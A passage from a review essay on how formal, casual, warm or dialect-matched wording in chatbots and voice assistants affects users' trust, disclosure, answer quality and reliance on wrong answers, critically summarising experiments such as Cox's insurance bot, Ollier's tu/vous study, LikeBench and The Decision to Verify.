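Formal language made a clear difference only when the bot asked for a medical history, and even then people were no more likely to say they would disclose it. The formal bot's ratings were about the same for medical history as for income, while the casual bot's fell sharply. The gap therefore seems to come from people penalising the casual bot rather than from formal wording adding authority. Cox explains this with expectancy violations theory, which holds that people judge someone harshly for behaving worse than expected. On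 this account, people expect a serious tone when asked about their health.

Participants' comments fit this explanation. Twelve people called the casual bot unprofessional and nobody said that about the formal one, though more people found the casual bot human-like (25 compared with 16). On average, people rated the casual bot no worse than the formal one when it asked about income or credit, although one person thought a friendly tone was fine for buying clothes but not for discussing finances.

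The credit-score result fits poorly with the idea that sensitivity makes the difference. The earlier survey had found people about equally willing to disclose a credit rating and a medical history, yet in this experiment the formal bot scored slightly lower when it asked for a credit score. Health may be a special case, or people may have wondered why an insurance bot needed their whole medical history and found the request more suspicious when the tone was informal. The experiment had no version with a harmless health question, so it can't separate these explanations.

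The competence result is also less certain than its published p-value of below .0001 suggests. The averages and spreads imply a p-value of about .003, or about .04 after correcting for comparisons among all six versions. The difference in appropriateness is much larger and more certain.

"Casual" also meant something narrower here than in most chatbot experiments. Cox set the level of formality with a score that counts types of word, each as a percentage of the text:

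F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) ÷ 2

Replacing one pronoun with a noun in every hundred words raises the formality score by one point. In English, phone conversations score about 36 and informational writing about 61. The formal bot scored 50.5 when it asked for a credit score, close to the score of a prepared speech. The formula doesn't count punctuation or slang, and the researchers tried to keep politeness and meaning the same in both versions. The experiment therefore suggests that casual wording can make a bot seem less competent even without emojis.

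### How formality changes the answers people give

In the second experiment, 156 people talked to a live, scripted bot about flossing. It asked how often they flossed, what got in the way and what might help. The casual and formal versions used the same questions and differed only in the messages around them. The difference in formality was modest, with scores of 40.5 and 47.5.

This time the casual bot seemed warmer (5.31 against 4.71 out of 7), and the two bots scored about equally for competence (4.61 and 4.57) and appropriateness (5.70 and 5.67). These ratings support the view that informality has no downside, at least for a health subject that few people find embarrassing. But an experiment with this many participants could have missed a drop of nearly half a point in the casual bot's perceived competence.

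People gave the formal bot better answers. Two researchers, who didn't know which bot each person had used, judged how specific each obstacle was and how practical each solution was. "I forget to do it regularly" got a middling grade, while an answer from a parent who had hidden the floss from a child and then couldn't find it got the top grade. Among the 112 people who didn't floss every day, those who used the formal bot gave fewer useless answers to both questions, though their answers were not noticeably longer. Both differences in quality were only just statistically significant (p = .037 and .039), so they need to be replicated.

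Credibility probably doesn't explain the better answers, because people found the two bots equally competent. Cox suggests that users imitated the bot, giving vaguer answers to vaguer language or matching the apparent effort in its messages. If so, formal wording might also improve answers about trivial subjects.

Kim, Lee and Gweon (2019), in *Comparing Data from Chatbot and Web Surveys*, found the opposite. They gave Korean adolescents, aged about 18 on average, a long questionnaire about internet use. The participants answered it on a web page or through a live chatbot, in formal or casual language. The researchers measured how much people varied their answers, because bored respondents often tick the same option all the way down a list. On a scale from 0 (no variation) towards 1, the 106 people who finished scored as follows:

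| Survey | Formal language | Casual language |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Web page | 0.53 | 0.50 |

People also enjoyed the casual chatbot more than the formal one (4.17 against 3.50 out of 5), but the two bots differed in more than formality. The formal bot used the original questionnaire items, some of them fragments such as "To relieve stressful events". The casual bot turned them into questions ("Do you surf the net to relieve kinda stressful events?") and added emojis and encouragement such as "Way to go!" *Should We Tailor the Talk?* (2025) likens the formal version to speech that shows no involvement with the listener. One participant complained that the researchers had "just moved existing survey to the messenger".

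Kim and colleagues compared a chatty bot with a form presented in a chat window, while Cox and Ooi compared two bots that both held a conversation. Kim and colleagues measured how much people varied their answers, which shows whether someone is ticking one box repeatedly but doesn't rule out random clicking. Cox and Ooi judged what people wrote. Both results could be right. A conversational bot may hold people's attention better than a form, and among conversational bots, a slightly more formal one may draw more useful answers.

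Neither experiment on survey answers compared a serious subject with a light one. Both research teams cite a study of job interviews, where candidates were more willing to confide in a serious, assertive bot than in a warm, cheerful one. Job interviews have high stakes for candidates, so the result fits the idea that such situations call for a formal manner. But the bots differed in overall personality, so formality may not be the reason.

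*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,800 people in which survey bots got more detailed and informative answers by asking people to elaborate, but made the experience slightly worse for them. The experiment did not vary formality.

### Health advice in plain, technical and official language

Some health evidence favours conversational wording. In *Chatbot-Delivered COVID-19 Vaccine Communication Message Preferences of Young Adults*, Weeks, Cooper and colleagues (2022) held four online focus groups with 13 young adults and seven public health workers. They compared written replies for VIRA, a vaccine chatbot from Johns Hopkins University, but did not chat with it. Participants found a reply credible when it both answered the question directly and built rapport through conversational wording and a sentence acknowledging the person's concern. One of these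 replies used the phrase "got your back" to describe safety monitoring, and a participant liked that this style "doesn't feel like I'm reading a newspaper or a research paper".

Other informal touches did harm. Jokes made replies less trustworthy, and one woman found it "weird and fake" for a chatbot to say "I wondered about that too". People seemed to accept casual wording but not a chatbot claiming to have shared their worries.

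The setting favoured a friendly bot. Eighteen of the 20 participants were already vaccinated, the researchers had excluded anyone who would definitely refuse vaccination, and several people said they trusted the replies because they came from Johns Hopkins. The study shows that conversational wording can be credible on a serious subject, but not that it is more credible than formal wording, because the researchers didn't test the same sympathetic facts in formal language.

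Technical language might also convey authority, though it isn't the same as formal language ("your systolic's a bit high" is both technical and casual). In *The Effects of a Health Care Chatbot's Complexity and Persona* (Biro, Linder and Neyens, 2023), 71 students spent up to 15 minutes asking a chatbot about blood pressure. A hidden experimenter sent prepared answers that gave the same information at either a school reading level or a more advanced one.

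Students who received the technical answers learned more. Based on the published model, when the bot introduced itself as a nurse, about 70% of students given technical answers improved by at least four questions on a test, compared with 47% of those given plain answers. The estimate is very imprecise, and people who read less easily than university students might learn more from plain answers. Technical wording had no detectable effect on trust, but only nine students distrusted the bot, so an effect would have been very hard to detect.

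*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) presented 61 community health workers in rural India with mock-ups of four bots that gave the same advice in different voices. One was neutral, one reported what most local health workers did, one told stories about individual colleagues, and one spoke formally for the health department. The workers chose which bots they preferred, then said whether they would follow specific advice, about half of which was wrong. Some cases had a clear answer, such as when to give a vaccine, and others were harder, such as what to do when a family resists a hospital birth.

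| Bot's voice | Preference comparisons won | Correct advice accepted, clear / harder cases | Wrong advice accepted, clear / harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 36% | 82% / 86% | 56% / 53% |
| Most local workers | 59% | 87% / 71% | 57% / 80% |
| Individual colleagues | 87% | 75% / 94% | 90% / 100% |
| Health department | 18% | 90% / 89% | 9% / 7% |

The official bot was the least popular, but workers were much better at telling its good advice from its bad. One said that "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared". This benefit differs from authority in the usual sense, which should also have made the bot's wrong advice more persuasive.

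It is unclear how much of this came from formal language, because the bots also had different names and pictures and attributed their advice to different sources. A worker may trust a story because a colleague supposedly lived through it, whatever the wording. The numbers are also small, since the percentages imply that workers accepted two of only 25 wrong answers from the official bot. That bot's results barely changed between clear and harder cases, so the experiment gives no sign that an official voice matters more when the right answer is uncertain, and harder cases do not necessarily have higher stakes.

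Risk and wording are linked more directly in language-model answers to parents. *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) asked 191 caregivers in the United States to rate GPT-4o's answers about children's infections, which were written in brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic styles. Medical disclaimers increased trust when the situation was risky but reduced confidence when it wasn't. A cautious, official sentence may therefore reassure a parent whose child is very sick but annoy one whose child has a cold.

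Caregivers tended to be more satisfied with answers they found warmer, but satisfaction was more strongly linked to usefulness. Some valued the emotional support, while others found it insincere and thought it made the answer less credible. The statistical model related satisfaction to ratings such as warmth and usefulness, not to the four styles, so it can't show whether formal answers were more satisfying than the others.

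People may also become more cautious in serious cases, whatever the tone. *But it sounded confident* (2026) compared confidently and tentatively worded medical advice from chatbots, and participants rated the chatbots as confident either way. In potentially serious cases, such as a child with a high fever, they were less willing to follow the advice than its apparent confidence would suggest. Confidence is not the same as formality, but the result suggests that rewording advice may not be enough to make people act on it when a mistake could be dangerous.

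People still want a friendly manner when the subject is serious. *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design* (2026) tested a chatbot that encouraged breast cancer screening. In their comments, 13% of people who used a polite version called it warm, caring or friendly, compared with 7% of those who used a direct version and 2% of the control group. One person in the control group wished the bot had at least opened with "Hi" or "Hello". A formal bot can also use a greeting, which adds some warmth without slang or emojis.

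### Empathy and anger in legal advice

In *The Impact of Empathy in Conversational AI* (2024), Brunswicker, Rashidian and colleagues tested empathic wording in legal advice. They asked 277 people from Chicago to imagine a dispute with a landlord over a deposit, and half read a version designed to make them angry. Participants then used a live, scripted bot with empathic or neutral wording, or read a page of frequently asked questions.

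The empathic bot wrote "your deposit" where the neutral one wrote "the deposit", thanked people for their answers, suggested thinking the problem through together and said that it cared. It used "you", "we" and the active voice, which are also common in informal language. But it said "please" and "shall we" and avoided exclamation marks, so it was in some ways more formal than the informal bots in other experiments. The listed changes included no emoji, abbreviations or slang.

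The researchers measured trustworthiness with four questions, including whether the information was honest and whether the service had the ability to protect the user. This is close to credibility as most researchers define it. The averages, apparently out of 28, were:

| Source of advice | Calm version | Angry version |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral bot | 15.57 | 15.70 |
| Empathic bot | 17.58 | 15.23 |
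| Frequently asked questions | 16.30 | 16.77 |

Empathic wording raised trustworthiness by two points among calm users but not among angry ones, who gave the page of questions the highest score. The researchers had predicted that empathy would help angry people more. Perhaps it didn't because someone who wants a deposit back sees "we truly care about you" as a substitute for help.

The angry version also made the dispute more serious. It mentioned broken heating in a Chicago winter and a landlord who had kept a large deposit for weeks, so either the anger or the higher stakes could have removed the benefit. The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of which groups used the empathic bot and which read the angry version, so the result needs replication. Even if the result holds, it concerns sympathy more than informality.

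### Pleasure and practical purposes

Emojis may help most when people want to enjoy themselves. *Influence of the Use of Emojis by Chatbots on Interaction Satisfaction* (2025) reports two consumer experiments. In the first, emojis increased satisfaction, apparently by making people feel closer to the chatbot. In the second, emojis made people who were shopping for pleasure more satisfied but had no detectable effect on people who had a practical goal.

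This fits the idea that people want different things from a bot in different situations. Someone choosing a holiday may enjoy a playful conversation, while someone replacing a broken boiler probably wants it to end quickly. But although emojis did not raise the practical shoppers' satisfaction, they did not lower it either. Yu and Zhao's finding that emojis add warmth without necessarily adding competence also suggests that satisfaction is different from credibility.

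A practical task can have low stakes, such as buying printer paper, and an enjoyable one can have high stakes, such as choosing a wedding venue, where a mistake can be expensive. A company therefore can't tell from this result whether a bot that handles large payments should avoid emojis.

### Which stakes matter

"Stakes" can refer to the harm a wrong answer would do, the sensitivity of what a user has to reveal, or how upset the user already is. Researchers have varied the last two, but none of these experiments varied the harm from a wrong answer while keeping the subject the same. The best evidence that a style's drawbacks depend on the subject is still the medical-history result. That result concerns a request for information and comes from people who looked at a screenshot.

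Two experiments from other settings suggest that informality can do harm even when the subject is light. In Hashemi's experiment, the benefit of formal language did not differ reliably between travel and online security. In Lai and Mayiwar's large study of human email, smileys lowered perceived competence even when the message was about a social event. American readers rated mental-health information lower when ChatGPT used emojis, but that experiment had no light subject for comparison.

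There is less evidence about money. People trusted the extroverted AI financial adviser despite its worse advice, which suggests that a lively manner doesn't always reduce trust when money is involved. *The Decision to Verify* also cites a 2024 finding that people perceived less risk with warmer chatbots. If that is right, a bot's manner can change how high the stakes seem, so researchers need to measure perceived risk instead of assuming it from the subject. No experiment on government services seems to vary only formality. The study of the health-department bot comes closest, but it also varied the source of the advice.

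A direct test could use a bank's bot and one subject, such as a payment sent to the wrong account. Half the participants would have lost £5 and half £5,000. Within each group, half would get a casual bot and half a formal one, both giving the same information. If ratings varied about as much as in the furniture-shop experiment, the researchers would need roughly 850 people for an 80% chance of detecting that informality lowered ratings by half a point more when the loss was larger. That is more than four times as many people as in the medical-history experiment.

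Until someone runs such a test, a company has more reason to drop casual wording when its bot asks for medical records than to make the bot formal throughout. However, Cox warns that users may find it jarring when a single bot changes its style, and suggests handing them over to a second bot for the sensitive part.

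## How users differ, and whether agents should match them

Most of the results so far are averages, but people react differently, as American and Chinese readers' ratings of ChatGPT's replies with emojis suggest. A company could use the same register for everyone, choose one for each group of customers, or have its agent copy each person's style. Tailoring the language helps only if designers know which users prefer which style, and there is little evidence on that.

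### Older adults and a formal voice assistant

*Like My Aunt Dorothy* (Chin, Desai and colleagues, 2023) found some evidence that older people prefer informal language, contrary to what designers might assume. Each of the 58 participants, aged 50 to 80, was alone in a room with a smart speaker, whose voice assistant, RAVA, guided them through games on a tablet. A researcher in another room secretly operated RAVA from a script. The formal version said "RAVA is pleased to make your acquaintance", while the informal one said "Nice, I am excited to meet you." Both were polite and used the same voice.

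Unlike most others, this experiment compared a neutral assistant with a distinctly formal one. When 145 other adults rated the recordings from 1 (informal) to 7 (formal), the formal version scored 5.27 and the informal one 3.99, almost exactly the midpoint. The experiment could therefore test whether a formal manner adds authority.

The style had no detectable effect on how intelligent, trustworthy or likeable people found RAVA. But with about 29 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation.

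Participants aged 65 to 80 were much more willing to keep using the informal version of the assistant than the formal one, while those aged 50 to 64 had no preference. But the older group had only 24 people, about 12 for each version. The formal version also called itself "RAVA" instead of "I", and people may have disliked that more than the formality.

The researchers also asked people to complete the sentence "RAVA is like a ...". Older adults more often compared the formal version to professionals, such as librarians and teachers, and the informal one to friends and relatives, including the aunt in the paper's title. Formality apparently changed how they saw the assistant's role, as role theory would predict, but seeing it as a professional did not noticeably raise their opinion of its intelligence.

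### Formal and informal "you"

An English-speaking agent can stay near the middle of the formality scale, but a French one has to call the user either *tu* (informal) or *vous* (formal), and a German one has to choose between *du* and *Sie*. The Dutch tourism bots used different words for "you", but they also differed in many other ways.

In *The Terms of “You(s)”*, Ollier, Nißen and von Wangenheim (2022) varied only whether a health assistant used the formal or informal pronoun for “you”. In September 2019, 284 people in Switzerland, about half of them French speakers and half German speakers, clicked through the opening of a scripted conversation with the assistant, Mia, which was presented as coming from an insurance company. Afterwards, they rated Mia and said which form they would prefer, on a scale from 1 (informal) to 11 (formal).

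French speakers leaned towards *vous* (7.18) and German speakers towards *du* (4.72). This fits everyday usage, since French speakers commonly use *vous* with strangers, while German speakers move to *du* sooner. But these preferences were not reflected in the ratings of Mia, the bot. The pronoun made no significant difference overall, and its effect did not differ between the two languages (p = 0.89).

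Ollier and colleagues nevertheless say their predictions about the ratings were partly supported, because the expected pattern appeared in some combinations of age and gender. The table shows the differences in trust that their model predicts between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old, on a seven-point scale. They measured trust with three items, including "Mia is honest".

| Users | Informal "you" | Formal "you" |
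|---|---|---|
| French-speaking women | −1.4 | +1.5 |
| French-speaking men | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| German-speaking women | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| German-speaking men | −1.9 | −0.2 |

(The figures multiply the published yearly changes by 40. Their standard errors are between 0.6 and 0.8.)

The German result is plausible because older German speakers may find *du* from a stranger presumptuous, which could lower their trust in a bot that uses it. The French result is harder to explain, because the researchers had no reason to expect older women to prefer *vous* and older men *tu*.

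The sample was also too small for such a detailed analysis. Dividing 284 people by language, pronoun and gender leaves about 35 in each group to cover ages from 18 to 84. For French-speaking women, the model implies that a 40-year difference in age would change the pronoun's effect on willingness to recommend Mia by 5.4 points on a ten-point scale. So large a change is hard to believe for a single pronoun, because it is more than twice the typical difference between individuals.

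Ollier and colleagues found similar patterns for nine of their 11 measures, but people who trusted Mia also tended to rate it higher on the other eight, so the nine results are not independent. When the researchers compared how ratings changed with age in each pair of groups, only nine comparisons were statistically significant. Six of these compared French-speaking women addressed as *vous* with German-speaking men addressed as *du*, so they don't show which pronoun suits either group. Only one compared the two pronouns among people of the same language and gender. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for choosing a pronoun by age and gender, but it is good reason to doubt that people's stated preferences predict how they will rate an agent.

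### Honorifics in Korean and Japanese

Korean speakers show their relationship to the listener through verb endings. Korean has six speech styles, according to *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026), which describes language data for a banking app's assistant. Four are formal and depend on the social positions of the two people, and two are informal and used between people who are fairly close. Two of the formal styles are falling out of use.

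One of the informal styles in Korean, *haeyo*, is also polite. *LoCar* (2026), which tests in-car assistants, describes it as the most common spoken form among equals and in general social situations. The more formal *hapsyo* style suits first meetings and shows greater respect. A Korean agent can therefore be informal without being impolite by choosing the right verb ending, whereas an English one has to add words such as "please".

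In the *LoCar* tests, nearly all the language models interpreted single requests correctly, but they differed much more in how well they used these endings to control the honorific level. A model that slips from one level to another could sound rude or oddly distant even if the information stays the same.

There seems to be no published experiment in which Korean users rate the same agent at different speech levels. The closest, *Are polite agents always good?* (Park and Park, 2007), varied an agent's politeness and how close people felt to it. People generally preferred a polite agent, but when they felt close to it, they rated direct requests more favourably than indirect ones. The right manner may therefore change as a user gets to know an agent. *Improving User Impression in Spoken Dialog System with Gradual Speech Form Control* (Kageyama, Chiba and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea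 to Japanese, with a spoken system that changed its form of speech a little each time someone used it.

Japanese also has many words for "I", and these indicate more than formality. *Watakushi* is formal, *boku* and *ore* are masculine, *atashi* is feminine, and *washi* suggests an old man. In *Silver-Tongued and Sundry*, Fujii, Seaborn and Steeds (2024) showed 201 people in two regions of Japan videos of ChatGPT answering questions with ten forms of "I". The pronoun alone could affect how formal ChatGPT seemed and its apparent gender, age and region.

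An experiment that compared a formal "I" with a casual one could therefore be comparing, say, a refined woman with a young man. Designers can often avoid this problem by leaving the pronoun out, as Japanese speakers do. Fujii and colleagues asked about identity and formality rather than friendliness or credibility, so their results do not show which pronoun an agent should use.

Differences between countries may be as hard to summarise as those between languages. Matsuo, Miyamoto and Katagami surveyed people in Japan, the United States, China, France, Britain and Australia, and found that acceptance of an agent's politeness strategies varied by country. The influence of age and gender also varied, so a rule about older users that works in one country may fail in another.

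### Sounding casual and imitating a group

An agent can also adopt a sociolect, the variety of a language associated with a particular social group. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky et al., 2025) tested this with 498 Black Americans who spoke African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who used queer slang. Each person tried one agent that used standard American English and one that used the person's own sociolect.

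Participants watched short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could use the agent's suggestion or work out the answer themselves. The researchers had used GPT-4 to write the suggestions in advance, so participants did not talk to a live agent. The suggestions did not include the answer, so participants had to decide from the wording alone whether to rely on the agent.

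The researchers analysed the ratings of the roughly 400 people in each group who recognised the sociolect. The table shows which agent did better on each measure and by how many standard deviations. Differences of about 0.2 are usually considered small.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer-slang users |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Standard English, by 0.19 | No clear difference (0.03) |
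| Satisfaction | Standard English, by 0.20 | No clear difference (0.07) |
| Lower frustration | Standard English, by 0.21 | Standard English, by 0.25 |
| Social presence | No clear difference (0.05) | Queer slang, by 0.23 |
| Use of the agent's suggestions | Standard English, by 0.12 | No clear difference (0.08) |
| Overall preference | Standard English, by 0.44 | No clear difference (0.01) |

According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the standard-English agent, but the difference was not statistically significant for queer-slang users (p = 0.09).

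Queer-slang users felt more contact with the slang agent than with the standard agent, but they did not trust it more and found it more frustrating. Those who felt more contact with the slang agent also tended to use more of its suggestions, but the group as a whole used no more suggestions from it than from the standard agent. The pattern was similar in the furniture-shop experiment.

Participants' comments help explain the results. Among queer-slang users, 32% of comments about the slang agent expressed positive emotions, and one person wrote "I enjoy being called diva!" But others thought it overdid the slang, and one pointed out that people who use such slang "don't talk like that constantly". The researchers had asked GPT-4 to imitate drag performers and other celebrities, so the agent may have sounded more like a performer than a friend.

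Some speakers of African American English thought their agent sounded fake or mocked Black people. One disliked the idea of an AI using the dialect, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. Others objected to the dialect itself as "improper English", a common prejudice about a dialect that has its own consistent grammar. These reactions could all lower trust, but more accurate imitation would only help with the complaint that the agent sounded fake. It would not satisfy people who think a machine has no right to use the dialect, or people who think an AI should speak standard English.

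These objections do not apply to ordinary informal language. Anyone can write "it'll" or "no worries" without claiming to belong to a group, whereas a sociolect implies a shared background that a program does not have. Dialect is also separate from formality, because people can speak African American English formally or informally.

The standard-English agent used warm, fairly neutral English, with phrases such as "I'd be happy to help". Basoah and colleagues therefore compared a sociolect with a friendly standard register, and their results do not show that African American English speakers want a formal agent. If anything, the results suggest that one such register can work reasonably well for quite different groups. The informal version of RAVA was also close to neutral, and older adults were happy to keep using it.

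### How an agent copies a user's style

An agent can adapt to how a person talks instead of guessing their preferred style from their age or background. People often adapt their style to each other, and in an earlier study people liked whichever agent shared their conversational style. Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues (2019), in *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent*, built a live voice agent that automatically adapted its style to the user's.

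The agent measured how often the user said pronouns such as "you" and "he", how long the user's utterances were, and how much the user repeated terms. It also measured speaking rate, pitch and loudness. To avoid sudden changes, it averaged each measure over the last five utterances. Its language model then produced ten possible replies with similar meanings, and the agent chose the one closest to the user's style. If 15% of a user's words were pronouns, and three possible replies contained 4%, 14% and 22%, an agent comparing only pronouns would choose the reply with 14%. Finally, the agent adjusted its voice, for example by speaking louder when the user became louder than usual.

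Of these measures, pronoun use comes closest to measuring formality. An agent that matched how formally users write would also have to count contractions, abbreviations, slang and emojis.

Thirty people discussed subjects such as films and a trip to London with the agent, for about 18 minutes on average. Half of them used a version that matched their style, and the rest used one that did not. Matching had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.22) or on how people rated the conversation (p = 0.84).

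Hoegen and colleagues then divided people by their own conversational style. "High-consideration" speakers leave longer pauses and give the other person space, while "high-involvement" speakers talk faster and overlap more. The 14 high-consideration speakers rated the matching agent 4.56 for trust and the other 3.60, a significant difference. The 16 high-involvement speakers rated the two about equally (4.30 and 4.36, respectively).

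The abstract presents the gain among high-consideration speakers as the main result, but only five of them used the agent that did not match their style, so one or two unusually distrustful people could have produced much of that gain. The test of whether matching affected the two kinds of speaker differently was also not statistically significant (p = 0.079). The experiment shows that an agent can copy a person's style during a conversation, but it provides little evidence that this makes people trust the agent more.

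The researchers warn that matching can also make things worse, as when an agent frustrates a user and then copies the frustration in the user's voice. An upset customer who writes "WHERE IS MY ORDER???" probably doesn't want a reply in capitals. A casual message doesn't always call for a casual answer either, since someone may write "wheres my parcel" to save time and still expect a careful reply.

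An agent that copies everything could also imitate a user's dialect. In the sociolect experiment, the agent used the dialect of participants' group, but participants had to answer in standard English, so the experiment does not show how people would react to having their dialect copied. Still, those who found the agent's use of dialect presumptuous might well object to an agent that picks up their dialect halfway through a conversation. It would be safer to match only features that do not mark a group, such as message length or emoji use.

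### How well language models match register

Language models can adapt to a user's register without being given a list of features to count. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models do this. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, played 50 invented users with detailed personalities and preferred ways of talking. Each user had ten conversations with each model, which had to work out the user's preferences from their messages.

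After every reply, the simulated user scored seven qualities from 1 to 5. One was "formality matching", which covers whether the reply fits the user's casual or formal register, emoji use and slang. The others included humour, length and emotional tone.

| Model | Formality matching | Average of all seven qualities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.04 | 3.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.81 | 3.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.46 | 3.39 |
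| DeepSeek R1 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.45 | 2.87 |

Formality matching had the second-lowest average of the seven qualities, just above humour. The gap between the best and worst models was large, so the choice of model may affect an agent's register as much as its designer's instructions do. Models released since then may do better.

The models' average scores for pleasing a user mostly rose over the first three conversations, then fell as the conversations became more complicated, even though the models had learned more about the user by then. The researchers tried having each model update a short summary of the user's preferences, including formality, after every turn. This raised GPT-5's overall score from 3.94 to 4.06 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 3.83 to 3.91, but did not help the other three. GPT-5 also tended to joke more as a conversation went on, even with users who disliked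 humour.

*LikeBench* measures whether a model can match a register, but not whether real people would like the result or believe the agent more. The scoring assumes that a matching reply is better, which experiments with people would have to test. The researchers checked the scores by reviewing conversations for only five of the 50 invented users. Matching could also make an agent seem friendlier but less credible. For example, a user who writes in slang may enjoy getting slang back but doubt the medical advice that comes with it.

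Another option is to let users choose a tone in their settings, as ChatGPT and some other assistants do, so the agent doesn't have to infer it. This respects people's wishes, but Mia's users show that people may not rate the style they ask for any higher. If many users turn emojis off, a company learns that they prefer plain text, but not whether they found the agent less credible when it used emojis.

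## Whether a friendlier manner changes what people believe and do

People's preference for a tone matters less if the tone doesn't affect what they do with an agent's answers, and few experiments have tested whether it does. In one of them, the charity experiment by Genç and colleagues, an authoritative manner did not detectably change how much people donated. Most recent evidence comes from language models with a warm manner, so it only partly concerns informal language.

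Credibility is also different from reliability, which is how often an agent's answers are right. People who can't tell the two apart may show overreliance (accepting a wrong answer) or underreliance (rejecting a right one). A friendlier manner could increase overreliance without changing any facts in the answers. With a language model, it could also change the facts, because the model generates tone and content together.

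### Agreeing with a wrong answer

*The Decision to Verify* tested overreliance with 199 people and a live bot built on GPT-4.1. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, with the bot's answer shown next to each one. Three of the bot's answers were wrong, though not the same three for everyone. When asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, for example, some people saw the right answer (bottlenose dolphins) and others a wrong one (Asian elephants). Participants could ask the bot more questions, click through to a Google search or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

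Some participants used a neutral bot and others a warm one. The researchers had the warm bot rewrite the neutral bot's answers, so both gave the same facts. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", contained emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further ("I'd be happy to dive in with you!"). Of these features, only the emojis, exclamation marks and contractions are informal. Participants rated the warm bot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78.

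When the bot was wrong, people were more likely to choose its answer if it was warm. Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement (the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing). In the published model, a typical participant's chance of agreeing rises from about 35% to 53%. The estimate is imprecise, and the true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1-fold to 3.9-fold.

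| Outcome | Effect of the warm bot (log-odds) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the bot when it was wrong | +0.72 | .030 |
| Agreeing with the bot when it was right | +0.66 | .057 |
| Agreeing with the bot, all questions | +0.47 | .077 |
| Choosing the right answer when the bot was wrong | −0.29 | .347 |
| Choosing the right answer, all questions | +0.18 | .225 |

The researchers emphasise the increase in agreement with wrong answers because only that result is statistically significant. But warmth increased agreement with right answers by almost as much, so people may have gone along with the warm bot more often whatever it said. If so, the effect on people's accuracy depends on how often the bot is right. This bot was wrong half the time by design. With a more reliable bot, extra agreement could make people more accurate.

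People who got a wrong answer from the warm bot were not detectably less accurate either. Each question had three wrong options, so some of the people who followed the bot might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer.

The main result needs replication because it is the only significant one among the paper's tests of warmth. The statistical model controls for people's trust in chatbots, their confidence, the number of pages they visited and how difficult they thought each question was for the bot. The researchers measured these after people had seen a warm or neutral answer, so warmth could have affected them. The 0.72 is therefore a direct effect, and the total effect could be larger or smaller.

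In an experiment with 407 people, the same researchers found that greetings, praise and emojis did not detectably change trust. If both results hold, a friendly manner can influence which answer people choose without affecting how much they say they trust the bot.

### Who checks the answer

The bot's warmth did not detectably change whether people looked for other sources. Their own habits mattered far more. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People were no more likely to check an answer when the bot was wrong, which suggests they couldn't tell which answers needed checking.

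Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of checking. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit ordinary websites and more likely to ask the bot further questions. One participant, who used ChatGPT throughout the day, admitted to "kind of blindly" trusting it. However, the researchers measured trust at the end of the experiment, so some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked the answers and found mistakes.

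Checking did not reliably help. People who visited more non-AI websites were no more accurate, though those who consulted other AI tools did somewhat better. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict or are easy to misread, so a web search would probably help more with simpler facts. When the bot was wrong, people who knew more about how chatbots work were more likely to find the right answer, although they didn't check more often.

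Only seven people mentioned the bot's warmth when they explained how they decided whether to trust it. Four saw it as a drawback and three as an advantage. The researchers conclude that warmth works subconsciously, but people may have noticed it and not thought it worth mentioning. The sample may also be unusual, because most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the tracking extension.

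### Finding the way with a friendly bot

A friendly manner could also help people complete a task. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had 470 people in the United States look for an embassy on a map of an imaginary city. Of these, 312 asked NAVI for directions, a live bot built on GPT-4.1 that the researchers had instructed to be either friendly or direct. The other 158 clicked through written directions instead. Everyone had eight minutes to choose one of 15 numbered buildings.

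People who used the friendly bot were more satisfied with the conversation, scoring it 101.9 on a scale from 19 to 133, compared with 95.9 for the direct bot. The scale adds up 19 seven-point questions, so the gap is about a third of a point per question. About 76% of the friendly bot's users found the embassy, compared with 62% of the direct bot's users, and the true gap could plausibly be between 4 and 24 percentage points.

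The friendly bot differed in more than tone, though. It used more words per message, repeated instructions when people seemed confused, and sometimes added remarks about nearby landmarks. The researchers meant the remarks to build rapport, not to help with navigation, but repeating a direction can help someone who is lost. Both bots described the same route, but the friendly one may have explained it better.

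The written directions produced the highest success rate, so people evidently didn't need encouragement to find the embassy. Derner and colleagues suggest that writing questions and reading the replies took time and effort that the simple task didn't require. A company that wants customers to find its office might therefore do better with a page of directions than with a bot in either style.

Satisfaction did not reliably indicate success. People who found the embassy were not detectably more satisfied than those who didn't, perhaps because nobody was told whether they had chosen the right building. More of the friendly bot's users succeeded, but they did not rate it as significantly more helpful. Frequent chatbot users enjoyed the conversation more than other people did but were less likely to find the embassy.

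The bot's style had little effect on how people wrote. They sent the friendly and direct bots about the same number of messages, of about the same length. People followed some of the bot's word choices, including its use of numbers, but did not adopt its overall style. This gives little support to Cox's suggestion that people give vaguer answers because they imitate a casual bot, although asking for directions is very different from describing flossing habits.

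The researchers describe the friendly style as warm, polite and supportive, and did not set out to vary formality. A formal bot could also encourage people and repeat its directions, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether casual wording would help. The researchers also didn't measure credibility.

### Whether warmth makes an agent seem less competent

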